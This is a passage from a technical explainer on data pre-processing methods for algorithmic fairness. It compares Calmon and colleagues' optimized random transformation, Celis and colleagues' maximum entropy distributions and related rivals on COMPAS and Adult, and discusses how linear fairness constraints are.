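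Calmon and colleagues show that the problem is convex if Δ is convex in the new distribution and the measure of the gap between groups is quasiconvex. Quasiconvex means that the points where the measure is below any given level form a convex set. When the constraint compares pairs of groups, the measure must be quasiconvex in both rates jointly. KL divergence, TV and many other common distances satisfy the condition on Δ. The ratio constraint is also suitable, because multiplying out the denominator makes it linear. A standard solver can then find the best rule overall, rather than one that is only locally best.

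### The COMPAS experiment

In the preprint, Calmon and colleagues tested the method on around 5,000 COMPAS records. The groups were the four combinations of sex and race (African-American or white). The features were age category, number of prior offences and degree of the charge, and the outcome was whether the person reoffended. For Δ, they used the KL divergence with the original distribution as the first argument.

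They set the penalties by judgement. Moving age or prior offences to an adjacent category had a penalty of 1. Changing the degree of the charge, or changing a record from reoffending to not reoffending, had a penalty of 2. Changing a record from not reoffending to reoffending, or moving age or prior offences by more than one category, had a penalty of 10,000. With a cap of 0.5, changes with this last penalty could happen to at most one in 20,000 records of any kind.

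They first fixed the cap c at 0.25 and varied ε. Near ε = 0.2, the solver could no longer find a rule that satisfied all the constraints. Above 0.59, the original data already met the requirement, so the best rule changed nothing. Between these values the KL divergence varied smoothly with ε.

The main results use ε = 0.1 and c = 0.5. The optimal KL divergence was 0.021, and the recorded reoffending rates changed as follows:

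| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |

These numbers result largely from the penalties. The rule could hardly ever turn a non-reoffender into a reoffender, so the lowest rate, 36.7%, could not rise. Every other rate had to come within 10% of it, so none could exceed 40.4%, and both groups of men ended at exactly that limit.

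However, the results don't quite fit the printed penalties. If removing a reoffence had a penalty of 2, a cap of 0.5 would allow this change for at most a quarter of recorded reoffenders, and the rate for African-American men could not fall below 44.5%. A penalty of 1 would allow the reported 40.4% and explain why the problem stopped having solutions near ε = 0.2 in the first test, so the experiment probably used 1.

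The rule changed recorded ages as well as outcomes. For young African-American men who had reoffended, it most often changed the outcome to no reoffence, and next most often changed the age category from under 25 to 25–45. It made the same kinds of change for young white men who had reoffended, but with lower probability. As a side effect, the recorded reoffending rate rose among middle-aged white men with one to three prior offences, even though the rule almost never added a reoffence, because records moved into this category kept their outcomes.

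This experiment shows how far the method can depart from the facts. It removed reoffences from the records of almost a third of the African-American men who had them. That might be defensible if police arrest black men more readily, since the dataset counts any re-arrest as reoffending. But the data do not show which arrests were unjustified, and there is no similar argument for changing people's ages. Calmon and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of technical feasibility and do not comment on the social questions.

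### The Adult experiment

For the Adult dataset, the preprint uses race and sex as protected attributes, age in decades and years of education as features, and high or low income as the outcome. Here Δ is the L1 distance, which is twice the total variation distance. The constraint compares each group's rate of high income with the original overall rate.

Calmon and colleagues directly limited the probabilities of particular changes. The rule could never reduce someone's education, add more than one year to it, or change their age by more than a decade. Within these limits, it could lower their income without changing their age with probability up to 10%, and change their age by a decade with probability up to 5%. Raising their income without changing their age was unrestricted.

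With ε = 0.15, the optimal L1 distance was 0.014, so TV was 0.007. The rule may have altered more than 0.7% of records, because changes that cancel out across groups do not count towards Δ. The share of women with a high income rose, most among well-educated older women and younger women with eight years of education, while the share among men fell by much less. Some subgroups changed by more than 15%, since the constraint applies to whole groups and not to each combination of age and education.

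### What happened when models trained on the data

In the conference paper, Calmon and colleagues tested models trained on the altered data. They used TV as the distance for both datasets, and the only protected attribute was race in COMPAS and sex in Adult. They set ε to 0.05 or 0.1 and trained logistic regression and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one.

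The method brought the gap between groups in the models' predictions on unseen records close to the chosen ε. Deleting the protected attribute reduced the gap less than the method did on both COMPAS and Adult. On COMPAS, deletion barely lowered accuracy but left much of the gap, while on Adult it still reduced the gap substantially.

The altered data made the models less accurate. On COMPAS, accuracy fell more than with *Learning Fair Representations* (LFR), an earlier method that encodes records in a new form and also reduced the gap. Calmon and colleagues suggest that LFR has more freedom because it does not have to keep the original columns or limit distortion. On Adult, LFR lost less accuracy but reduced the gap only slightly. Calmon and colleagues used LFR's recommended settings without tuning, and do not claim that their method is better overall.

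Reviewers criticised this comparison in the peer reviews that NIPS published for *Optimized Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (2017). One wrote that LFR appeared to dominate on COMPAS, and that the losses in AUC were much larger than the difference between logistic regression and random forests. Another considered the comparison unfair because LFR had not been tuned.

Celis and colleagues later ran the method with decision trees, with mixed results. On Adult, it raised the statistical rate of the predictions from 0.36 to 0.97, while accuracy fell from 80% to 77%. Reweighing reached a rate of 0.85 with 78% accuracy. On the small COMPAS dataset, with race as the protected attribute, the method raised the rate from 0.75 to 0.85 but reduced accuracy from 66% to 58%, whereas reweighing reached 0.96 with 65% accuracy. They appear to have tested the trees on unaltered records, which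 would put the method at a disadvantage because Calmon and colleagues designed it to also alter the records a model receives in use.

### The method does not prescribe a distance

The method does not fix the distance Δ. The experiments in the conference paper use total variation (TV), which Celis and colleagues describe as part of the method, but the preprint uses KL divergence for COMPAS and L1 distance for Adult. The choice affects the result because TV allows the rule to eliminate a combination of features and outcome that appears in the original data, while KL divergence with the original distribution as its first argument does not. The tolerance ε can be set to any value, although Celis and colleagues list the method as handling only exact statistical parity.

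### How many records the guarantee needs

The solver has only a sample, and its rule may work less well on new people from the same population. Calmon and colleagues prove a limit on this. With probability 1 − β, the gap between groups exceeds ε on new data by no more than a constant times

√( (m/n) log(1 + n/m) + (1/n) log(1/β) ),

where n is the number of records in the sample and m is the number of possible records. The same limit applies to the increase in the distance Δ, measured here by the L1 distance. The theorem assumes that every combination of group and outcome occurs in the sample.

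The important quantity is the number of observed records per possible record. For 5,000 records, a domain of 144 possible records and β = 0.05, the expression equals 0.32, which is too large to be much use for a target of ε = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.1 takes around 650 observed records per possible record, or about 94,000 records for this domain and about 680 million for one with twenty yes/no attributes. The preprint included m in the constant without showing it, and a NIPS reviewer objected that the required sample grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The conference paper shows m explicitly.

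This is a worst-case limit, and results on unseen records were much closer to their targets than it guarantees. The distortion cap needs no such allowance for sampling error because it applies to the rule itself, so it holds for each kind of record, however common that kind is in the population.

### Objections and replies

Celis and colleagues object that the problem has a variable for every point in the domain, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The full rule needs even more variables, because it assigns a probability to each combination of an old record with new features and a new outcome. For the small COMPAS domain with four groups, that is 144 × 36 = 5,184 variables. With twenty yes/no attributes, one of them the group, there would be about 550 billion. A program can reduce the number by leaving out any change that the penalties forbid. Calmon and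 colleagues' experiments took minutes on a laptop, but they used only two or three features each. Celis and colleagues found the method slower than their own maximum entropy method on small domains, and could not run it on the larger version of COMPAS.

**Conflicting limits.** Several NIPS reviewers pointed out that the limits on groups and individuals can conflict, so there may be no solution. Calmon and colleagues explain in a short guide to their code that the software checks for this before going further. If there is no solution, the data cannot meet the chosen standard of parity without larger changes to individuals than the user was willing to accept, and the user must relax one of the limits. The user can instead minimise the gap between groups subject to the distortion cap, which always has a solution because leaving every record unchanged satisfies the cap.

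*Impact of Data Processing on Fairness in Supervised Learning* (Khodadadian, Ghassami and Kiyavash, 2021) optimises a random rule that alters only the features entering an existing model. The rule minimises the gap between groups while keeping the average prediction error below a limit. The paper measures this gap among people with the same true outcome, and when it uses TV as the measure, the problem becomes a linear program. The error limit can still be impossible to meet if no change to the inputs makes the existing model accurate enough.

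Another reviewer worried that a cap on the expected penalty still allows drastic changes to a few people's records. A highly suitable loan applicant might, with low probability, be given the features of an unsuitable one. The method can prevent such changes by giving them an infinite penalty or a maximum probability of zero, as Calmon and colleagues did for large changes of age in the Adult dataset, but the user has to anticipate which changes are unacceptable.

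The method also alters the records of people who apply after the model is in use. Their outcomes are not yet known, so the rule for them averages over the possible outcomes. Suppose applicants with a certain profile have a 30% chance of approval, and the original rule moves them to a higher income band with probability 10% if approved and 30% if refused. A new applicant with that profile then moves up with probability 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%. Distortion caps that do not depend on the outcome also hold for new applicants.

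Having to alter new applicants' records may be the most serious practical obstacle. A lender would be judging people partly on randomly altered information, and two identical applicants could receive different decisions. The lender would also struggle to explain a refusal based on an income the applicant doesn't have. Reweighting avoids these problems because it affects only training. The rule also requires each new applicant's group, which a lender may be unable or forbidden to use, and the fairness guarantee no longer follows automatically if the model isn't given the group. Calmon and colleagues accept that using the group in a model may count as treating people differently because of it, but argue that the purpose and effect are to reduce unequal outcomes.

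For each dataset, someone must set the penalties for altering records by hand, deciding, for example, how a change of age compares with a change of criminal record. Calmon and colleagues say they chose their values for demonstration and leave the choice to practitioners. In the conference paper, even the caps for COMPAS differ by race, at 0.4 for African-American defendants and 0.3 for white defendants. The difficulty also came up when rakesh9177 submitted an implementation to Fairlearn, an open-source collection of fairness tools, in *ENH Optimized Preprocessing Algorithm nips 2016*. A reviewer of the code called the distortion function "crucial, but also quite tricky", and saw no obvious way to make it easy to use.

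An advantage of explicit penalties is that others can inspect and dispute them. Reweighting that uses only cell totals needs no such judgements about individuals, but FairWASP's transport costs also determine which records count as similar. In the COMPAS experiment, a single decision not to add reoffences largely determined the final rates of all four groups. Users of the method therefore have to justify the penalties as carefully as the fairness target.

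## Third view: learn a new distribution over every possible record

Calmon and colleagues' random rule needs a variable for every combination of an old record and a new one, so it only works on small domains. Celis and colleagues also want a debiased distribution over the whole domain, but they describe it with a formula that has one adjustable number per attribute. With d yes/no attributes, a program finds d numbers instead of 2^d probabilities, in time that grows only polynomially in d. A lender could then draw any number of artificial applications from the distribution and train a model on them.

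Celis and colleagues give two reasons for going beyond the observed records. A model trained only on the combinations of attributes in the file may generalise poorly. An organisation worried about privacy could also release artificial records instead of the originals.

### From averages to a formula

The method applies the principle of maximum entropy, which has its origins in statistical physics. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. If all we know about a distribution is a few averages, the principle recommends the most evenly spread distribution that has them, because any other choice would assume something we don't know. Maximising entropy is the same as minimising KL(p||q) when the prior q is uniform. Celis and colleagues choose a different prior, and look for the distribution closest to it that has the required averages:

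minimise Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

subject to Σ x p(x) = θ and Σ p(x) = 1.

Each record x is a list of d zeros and ones. The target vector θ lists the average that each attribute must have, which is the share of records where that attribute is one. If the first attribute in the loan file is membership of group B and the second is approval, θ = (0.5, 0.48) means that half of the applicants must come from B and 48% of all applicants must get a loan.

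To solve the problem, attach a multiplier λ_i to each average and a multiplier μ to the total probability. This gives the Lagrangian

L = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ) − Σ λ_i ( Σ x_i p(x) − θ_i ) − μ ( Σ p(x) − 1 ).

At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each p(x) is zero:

log( p(x) / q(x) ) + 1 − λ·x − μ = 0.

Here λ·x is the sum of the multipliers for the attributes on which record x has a "yes". Solving for p(x), and choosing μ so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives

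p(x) = q(x) exp(λ·x) / Z(λ), where Z(λ) = Σ q(x) exp(λ·x).

Every "yes" in a record therefore multiplies its prior probability by a fixed factor, exp(λ_i), before the whole distribution is rescaled. Substituting this formula back into the Lagrangian leaves a problem in the multipliers alone, the dual:

minimise h(λ) = log Z(λ) − λ·θ.

The slope of h in the direction of λ_i is the average of attribute i under p minus its target θ_i. At the minimum of h, all slopes are zero, so every average equals its target. Because h is convex, a descent method can find this minimum. The minimum exists as long as every target lies strictly between 0 and 1 and the prior covers the whole domain. If every applicant has the same value in some column, the lender can drop that column.

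The formula for the solution contains d multipliers and the prior, although Celis and colleagues say that the solution needs only d numbers. Their prior includes the observed records with their weights, so publishing the formula would also publish the data. The privacy advantage can only come from releasing artificial records instead, and some of these are copies of observed records.

### The prior

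The prior is a mixture of two distributions:

q = C·u + (1 − C)·w.

The uniform distribution u gives every possible record the same probability, and w is a reweighted version of the dataset. The mixing weight C lies between 0 and 1. Any C above zero gives every possible record some probability, so the solution covers the whole domain. Celis and colleagues use C = 0.5 in their main experiments, a choice they call arbitrary.

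The weights in w are Kamiran and Calders' weights without the factor for the size of the group, so the groups become equal in size. For the loan file, with weights scaled to an average of 1, the result is:

| Cell | Records | Weight | Share under w | Share under the prior, C = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | 36 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
| A, refused | 24 | 1.08 | 0.26 | 0.255 |
| B, approved | 12 | 2.00 | 0.24 | 0.245 |
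| B, refused | 28 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.255 |

Both groups have an approval rate of 48% under w. Mixing in the uniform distribution, where half of each group is approved, raises both rates to 49%.

The weighting algorithm has a parameter τ that sets the relative size of the groups by giving one group τ times the total weight of the other. Celis and colleagues present τ as the statistical rate that the weights should achieve, but a lemma in the paper shows that outcome rates under w are exactly equal for every value of τ. Setting τ to 0.8 therefore doesn't produce the gap in approval rates that a user applying the 80% rule might expect. With τ = 0.8 and group B as the smaller one, B makes up 44.4% of the weighted loan file and A 55.6%, and both have an approval rate of 48%.

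Mixing in the uniform distribution creates a small gap when τ is below 1, because the uniform part then makes up a larger fraction of the smaller group. In this example, with C = 0.5, the approval rates become 49.1% for B and 48.9% for A. The experiments all use τ = 1, which avoids this gap.

### Where parity comes from

Parity has to come from the prior, because the constraints only fix the share of group B and the share of approvals separately. Many tables with a large gap between the groups satisfy both constraints.

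Suppose the lender used the raw loan file as the prior and kept the target θ = (0.5, 0.48). The nearest distribution would meet both targets exactly, but approve 63% of group A and 33% of group B. The method cannot close this gap because it has only one factor for belonging to B and one for being approved. In the raw file, the odds of approval are 36/24 = 1.5 in group A and 12/28 = 0.43 in group B, so A's odds are 3.5 times as high. The factor for approval multiplies both odds equally, and the factor for group does not affect them, so the ratio remains 3.5 whatever the factors are.

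By the same argument, a prior that already satisfies parity helps the lender, because the ratio of the odds starts at 1 and stays there. With the mixed prior in the table, the solution is λ = (0, −0.040). Group B already has half of the probability and needs no correction. The slightly negative multiplier for approval lowers the common rate from 49% to 48%. The final shares are 0.24 for each approved cell and 0.26 for each refused cell.

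With more columns, parity in the prior no longer guarantees parity in the solution. Suppose the loan file also records whether applicants have a steady income. In group A, 90% of approved applicants and 50% of refused applicants have one, while in group B, 40% of both do. If the target for steady income is higher than its average in the prior, the optimisation puts more weight on applicants with steady incomes. This raises the approval rate in A, where steady income goes with approval, but hardly changes it in B. The multiplier for approval then lowers the rate in both groups to restore the overall 48%, but a gap remains between them.

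The size of the gap depends on the target vector, for which Celis and colleagues suggest two options. The reweighted target takes every average from w. The balanced target sets the group share to one half and takes all other averages from the original data. For the plain loan file they are identical, but with the income column they differ. The share of applicants with steady incomes is 60.4% in the original file, 54.6% under w and 52.3% under the mixed prior. The balanced target therefore demands a bigger shift:

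| Target vector | Steady income | Approval rate, A | Approval rate, B | Statistical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | 54.6% | 48.2% | 47.8% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 60.4% | 48.8% | 47.2% | 0.97 |

Real data can show a larger difference. Soen, Husain and Nock reran the method with C = 0.5 in *Data Preprocessing to Mitigate Bias with Boosted Fair Mollifiers* (2020). On Adult, the statistical rate of the resulting distribution was 0.98 with the reweighted target but only 0.87 with the balanced one. On COMPAS, the reweighted target gave 0.98 for both sex and race, while the balanced one gave 0.92 for sex and 0.85 for race. Celis and colleagues had reported at least 0.98 in all six cases. The rerun fits the theory better and makes the reweighted target look safer when parity matters most.

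A lender that wanted exact parity could make it a constraint, as *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* does with its fairness requirements. If the user allows a tolerance ε, the dual gains a penalty of ε times the sum of the multipliers' absolute values. In Celis and colleagues' method, the lender would only need to add a target for the share of approved members of B. Together with the two existing targets, this would fix all four cells of the loan table, whatever other columns the file had. The computation would still be manageable, because a program could treat group and outcome as a single attribute with four values.

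### Why the sum over the domain is cheap

The dual has only d variables, but evaluating it seems to require the sum Z(λ) over all 2^d possible records. The form of the prior avoids this, because the sum splits into two easy parts. For the uniform part, the sum factors into one term per attribute:

Σ u(x) exp(λ·x) = (1 + exp(λ_1))/2 × (1 + exp(λ_2))/2 × … × (1 + exp(λ_d))/2.

Multiplying out the right-hand side produces one term for every combination of "yes" and "no", which gives the sum on the left. For the other part, w is zero outside the dataset, so a program only has to sum over the observed records. With 40 attributes and 100 applicants, computing Z(λ) takes 40 factors and at most 100 terms, instead of the full sum's 1.1 trillion or so terms.

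An attribute with several categories contributes one exponential per category to its factor. (Anyone implementing the method should follow the proof here and not the pseudocode in the appendix, which omits the 1 from each factor.)

The slope and curvature of h split in the same way. Celis and colleagues therefore use a version of Newton's method, starting with all multipliers at zero. At each step, it approximates h near the current point by a quadratic function and moves towards that function's lowest point within a small box. Computing the curvature is the part of evaluating h that takes the most operations, on the order of d²(N + d) for N distinct observed records.

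A program generates an artificial record by drawing one attribute at a time. The probability that the first attribute is a "yes" is a ratio of two sums, and the program can calculate both with the same method. It then draws each later attribute in the same way, given the values drawn so far. A complete record takes on the order of N·d² operations.

This approach would not work for arbitrary priors or domains. Singh and Vishnoi (2013), in *Entropy, Optimization and Counting*, prove that computing maximum entropy distributions is essentially as hard as approximately counting the domain's members. When they wrote, nobody knew how to do this efficiently for some domains, such as the ways of pairing up all the points in a general network. The domain of all combinations of yes/no attributes is easy in comparison, and the computation stays easy when the prior combines a uniform part with a small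 set of observed records.

### How large the multipliers can get

Proving that the computation is fast also requires a limit on the size of the multipliers, because the limit determines how far the solver must search, and very large multipliers take many digits to write down. Singh and Vishnoi had proved such a limit for the case without a prior, and Celis and colleagues adapt their argument.

At the optimum h is at most zero, since h(0) = log 1 = 0. Each individual term in the sum must therefore satisfy

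q(x) exp( λ·(x − θ) ) ≤ 1, and so λ·(x − θ) ≤ log( 1 / q(x) ).

The right-hand side is at most log(1/q_min), where q_min is the smallest prior probability of any record. Because the left-hand side is linear in x, the inequality also holds for averages of records, which means for every point in the cube from 0 to 1 in each direction. If every target is at least η away from both 0 and 1, one can move a distance η from θ in the direction of λ and stay inside the cube. At that point the left-hand side equals η times the length of λ, so

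length of λ ≤ log( 1/q_min ) / η.

The uniform part gives every record a probability of at least C/2^d. This makes log(1/q_min) at most d log 2 + log(1/C).

The published lemma mistakenly gives d log(1/C) here. With C = 1, the prior is uniform and the printed limit is zero, so all multipliers would have to be zero whatever the targets were. But a uniform prior with a target of 48% for one attribute needs a multiplier of log(0.48/0.52) = −0.08. The printed limit is too small for C above roughly one half. At the default of C = 0.5, the correct value is only slightly larger, (d + 1) log 2 instead of d log 2. The corrected limit still grows in proportion to d, so the conclusion that the method runs in polynomial time still holds.

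The limit on the multipliers gets looser when a target is close to 0 or 1. If only one applicant in a thousand has some attribute, η is at most 0.001 and the multipliers could in principle be very large. But this is a worst case. For the plain loan file, the limit is about 4.3, while the actual multipliers are 0 and −0.04.

An approximate solution is good enough. Singh and Vishnoi point out that if the solver stops when h is ε above its minimum, the KL divergence between the exact and approximate solutions, with the exact solution as the first argument, is ε. By a standard inequality, the total variation distance between them is at most √(ε/2). An ε of 0.0001 therefore keeps every attribute's average within about 0.7 percentage points of its target.

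### What the fairness guarantee is worth

Celis and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the statistical rate of the solution. It applies when the target for the group share is between 1/2 and 1/(1 + τ), which both suggested target vectors satisfy. The statistical rate is then at least

τ − 4δ(1 + τ) / (C + 4δ).

Here δ measures how far the optimisation moves the prior. The optimisation can change the joint probability of belonging to A and having a favourable outcome, and the same probability for B, and δ is the larger of these two changes. If δ is zero, the solution keeps the prior's parity. With τ = 1 and C = 0.5, the guarantee falls quickly as δ grows and reaches zero at δ = 0.125.

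The limit was strong in one experiment and weak in another. On the small COMPAS dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, it guaranteed a statistical rate of at least 0.85, and Celis and colleagues observed 0.98. On Adult it guaranteed only 0.23, while the observed rate was about 0.97. Solving the formula for δ gives about 0.01 on COMPAS and 0.08 on Adult. In the steady-income example with the balanced target, δ is 0.009, which guarantees a rate of 0.87, while the actual rate is 0.97.

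Soen and colleagues criticise the guarantee because it depends on the data. Nobody knows δ until the solver has finished, so a lender can't use the theorem to promise a level of fairness in advance. The theorem is not much use afterwards either, because anyone who can calculate δ can also calculate the exact statistical rate that the theorem bounds. Calculating δ requires the probability that someone is both approved and in group A, and the same for group B. Dividing these by the group shares, which are known from θ, gives the two approval rates and hence the statistical rate. The theorem does explain why a solution close to a fair prior should be nearly fair.

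### Results on Adult

Celis and colleagues compared their method with reweighing, with Calmon and colleagues' method, and with a weighting scheme by Gary King and Langche Zeng that equalises only the size of the groups. They split each dataset into five parts, built each distribution from four of them and kept the fifth for testing. They then drew 10,000 records from each distribution and trained a decision tree on them. They repeated this 100 times for each split, so every figure is an average over 500 runs.

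Celis and colleagues used a simplified version of Adult with only sex, race, age and years of education as inputs. Its domain has 504 possible records, and sex is the protected attribute. The first two columns of numbers describe the generated data, and the next two describe the decision tree's predictions on the test records.

| Method | Statistical rate, data | Representation rate, data | Statistical rate, tree | Accuracy, tree | Time |
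|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 80% | – |
| Prior alone | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 75% | 0.7 s |
| Maximum entropy, reweighted target | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 77% | 10 s |
| Maximum entropy, balanced target | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 76% | 10 s |
| Calmon and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.97 | 77% | 62 s |
| Reweighing | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 78% | 0.2 s |
| King and Zeng | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 80% | 0.6 s |

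The maximum entropy method corrects both the groups' sizes and their outcomes, whereas each of the three rival methods corrects only one. It produces a fairer tree than reweighing does. Calmon and colleagues' method gives a slightly fairer tree still, with about the same accuracy, but the difference is within the variation across splits. On a domain this small, the main advantage of maximum entropy over their method is speed. King and Zeng's method equalises group sizes, but the tree's statistical rate stays at 0.36, so equalising group sizes alone does not make outcomes fairer.

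The prior alone performs almost as well as the full method on fairness, as expected if parity comes from the prior. The optimisation mainly brings the distribution back towards the raw data. It reduced the KL divergence between the two from 1.23 to 0.24 and raised accuracy by one or two percentage points.

### How much accuracy there was to lose

Celis and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy, at most three percentage points for the reweighted target, as minimal. Whether it is small depends on how much a model can learn from these columns. According to the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, 76.07% of the people in the full dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a program that always predicted a low income would be right about 76% of the time.

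The tree trained on raw data is only about four percentage points more accurate than a constant guess. That lead shrinks to about one point with the reweighted target and disappears with the balanced target. The tree trained on the prior alone does slightly worse than the constant guess, while reweighing keeps about half of the original lead. A constant prediction is also the same for both groups, so a high statistical rate and 76% accuracy are together weak evidence that the repaired data preserved anything useful about income. The trees did not predict the same thing for everyone, because with no predicted high incomes in either group, their statistical rate would be undefined.

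Part of the problem is the simplified dataset. With all the columns, including occupation, marital status and working hours, most of the algorithms that the University of Toronto lists were already 83% to 86% accurate in 1996. Repairs would have more accuracy to lose on those columns, so a comparison would better show how much each one loses. The test labels are also the original incomes, which contain the gap that the methods remove, so even a perfect repair would lose some accuracy.

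### Results on COMPAS

COMPAS is more informative about accuracy because its two outcomes are closer to equally common. The table gives the statistical rate of the tree's predictions, followed by the tree's accuracy.

| Version and protected attribute | Raw data | Maximum entropy, reweighted target | Maximum entropy, balanced target | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, sex | 0.72 / 66% | 0.95 / 64% | 0.96 / 65% | 0.93 / 66% |
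| Small, race | 0.75 / 66% | 0.96 / 65% | 0.94 / 65% | 0.96 / 65% |
| Large, sex | 0.73 / 65% | 0.88 / 63% | 0.85 / 63% | 0.79 / 62% |
| Large, race | 0.72 / 66% | 0.91 / 64% | 0.91 / 63% | 0.85 / 41% |

On the small version, there is little reason to prefer maximum entropy to reweighing if only the model matters. Reweighing produces a model that is about as fair and accurate, and it takes 0.04 seconds instead of 2.5. But it leaves the representation rate between women and men at 0.24, while maximum entropy raises it to 0.98.

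The large version best tests the method's central claim. Celis and colleagues list attribute sizes that multiply to about 3.2 × 10^11 possible records, more than twice the 1.4 × 10^11 they report. The maximum entropy method ran on this domain in 40 seconds on an ordinary laptop processor, while Calmon and colleagues' method could not run on it. Trees trained on the maximum entropy data were fairer for both sex and race than trees trained with reweighing, but fell well short of the near-perfect parity in that data.

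The comparison for race is doubtful. Reweighing's accuracy of 41% is worse than tossing a coin, and its representation rate fell from 0.06 in the raw data to 0.01, even though reweighing is supposed to preserve group shares, so something may have gone wrong in that run. The result for sex, an improvement from 0.79 to 0.88 with the reweighted target, is better evidence. But most of the improvement again comes from the prior, which reached 0.89 for both sex and race without optimisation, at the same accuracy.

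### A rival that starts from equal groups

Soen and colleagues object that fixing only single-attribute averages discards the relationships between attributes. They argue that the learned distribution would be accurate only if the attributes were independent, in which case there would be no unfairness to correct. This would be right if the prior were uniform, but Celis and colleagues' prior also contains the weighted records. These carry the relationships between attributes such as income and age, though the uniform part of the prior weakens them.

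Their alternative works in the opposite direction, starting with a fair distribution and making it more accurate. At first, all groups are equally large and the records within each group follow the data. In each round, the method trains a small decision tree to distinguish the current distribution from the real data, using only the unprotected attributes, and then shifts probability towards records that look more like the real ones. The permitted shift halves with every round, so the total shift is limited however many rounds there are. This lets Soen and colleagues guarantee a minimum representation rate in advance, whatever the data look like.

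On Adult, their distributions were much closer to held-out data than the two maximum entropy versions were, with a KL divergence (data first) of about 0.09, compared with 0.48 and 0.90. But their statistical rate was only about 0.37 to 0.38, barely above the raw data's 0.36. They stayed close to the data partly because they left the income gap between men and women almost unchanged. The decision-tree versions took between 23 and 39 minutes, whereas maximum entropy took less than a second in the same experiments.

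The final version, *Fair Densities via Boosting the Sufficient Statistics of Exponential Families* (2023), adds a guarantee for the statistical rate and extends more easily to continuous attributes such as exact income.

The maximum entropy method is also harder to use with several protected attributes. A lender could treat every combination of race and sex as a group, as Calmon and colleagues do, but Celis and colleagues say that improving fairness for each attribute independently seems to require additional ideas.

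## Which fairness requirements are linear

Celis and colleagues constrain only averages and rely on the prior for parity, which keeps their problem easy to solve. Imposing parity directly is harder because the condition is linear only if one fixes another quantity in advance, such as the approval rate or the group sizes.

### Why linearity helps

A requirement on a distribution p is linear if one can write it as

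Σ g(x) p(x) = b,

or with ≤ in place of the equals sign, where neither g nor b depends on p. Group B's share is linear, with g(x) = 1 for members of B and 0 for everyone else. The overall approval rate is linear too. So is a minimum representation rate, such as the requirement that B's share be at least 0.8 times A's.

If two distributions satisfy a linear requirement, so does every mixture of them, because the mixture's sum is a weighted average of their two sums. A set that contains every mixture of its members is convex. A distance is convex if its value at a mixture never exceeds the same weighted average of its values at the two distributions.

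Together, these properties rule out false local minima. Suppose a solver stops at an allowed distribution p although another allowed distribution, p\*, is closer to the prior. Every mixture of the two is also allowed, and even a small step from p towards p\* reduces the distance, so p is not a local minimum. If the distance is strictly convex, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions is always closer to the prior than the weighted average of their distances, there is also only one solution, since the midpoint between two equally good ones would be closer than either. KL(p||q) is strictly convex in p, but TV and the Wasserstein distance are only convex, so they can have several equally good solutions.

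### Parity is a product condition

Parity requires p(A, approved)/p(A) to equal p(B, approved)/p(B). Multiplying out and cancelling gives

p(A, approved) × p(B, refused) = p(A, refused) × p(B, approved).

This requirement is not linear, because the unknowns multiply each other, and a mixture of two fair tables can be unfair. In table 1 below, group A makes up 90% of applicants and the lender approves 90% of each group. In table 2, both figures are 10%.

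| | A, approved | A, refused | B, approved | B, refused | Rate in A | Rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 90% | 90% |
| Table 2 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 10% | 10% |
| Equal mixture | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.41 | 82% | 18% |

A bank would get the mixture by merging the files of two equally busy branches. Each branch treats the groups alike, but most members of A applied at the more generous one. Allowing a tolerance does not solve the problem, because both original tables pass the 80% rule but the mixture has a statistical rate of 0.22.

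The lack of convexity can produce strange repairs, such as reaching parity by almost deleting one group. Suppose half of a lender's applicants come from each group, and the lender approved 98% of A and 2% of B. With parity as the only constraint, two tables tie as the nearest to this data under KL(p||q). One gives group A 97.6% of the weight and approves 97.6% of each group. The other gives group A 2.4% of the weight and approves 2.4% of each group. Both have a divergence of 0.67, compared with 1.27 for the table with equal groups and 50% approval.

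If A made up 51% of the file, the table that keeps A would be slightly nearer, but a solver that started close to the other table could stop there. For a four-cell table, a second minimum can exist only if one group's odds of approval are more than e⁴ (about 55) times the other's. In the loan file, one group's odds are 3.5 times the other's, so the file has a single nearest parity table.

### Fixing the approval rate

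If the lender chooses a target approval rate t in advance, parity becomes one linear equation per group:

p(B, approved) − t × p(B) = 0,

and likewise for A. The group shares can still change. Tables 1 and 2 no longer cause trouble, because they have different approval rates and no single target allows both.

A tolerance also works. Xiong and colleagues require

max( r/t − 1, t/r − 1 ) ≤ ε,

where r is a group's rate of some outcome. Both terms must be at most ε, so r ≤ (1 + ε)t and r ≥ t/(1 + ε). The rate r equals S/W, where W is the group's total weight and S is the weight of its records with that outcome. Multiplying by W gives

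S ≤ (1 + ε) t W and S ≥ t W / (1 + ε).

S and W are sums of weights, so both inequalities are linear.

Multiplying by W also allows a group with zero weight to satisfy both inequalities. If the lender had approved nobody from B, S would be zero for that group, and the lower limit would force W to zero as well. The solver would then return a file that satisfies the fairness constraints but contains no members of B.

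Choosing the target is harder. Xiong and colleagues use the overall rate in the original data, but Calmon and colleagues concede that this may perpetuate old bias. In the loan file, any unjust refusals in group B have already lowered the 48% target. If the lender should have approved 60% of both groups, the repair would raise B's rate by too little and lower A's for no reason.

The overall rate also depends on each group's share of the applicants. If B had supplied 80 of the 100 applicants, with the same 60% and 30% approval rates, the target would have been 36%. The supposedly fair rate falls as the group that suffered discrimination gets larger. An unweighted average of the two rates would be 45% in either case, but that isn't necessarily the correct rate either. Calmon and colleagues call the choice of a fairer target largely an open question.

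### Fixing the group shares

The lender can instead keep the groups at 60% and 40% of the file. The denominators are then constants, and parity becomes

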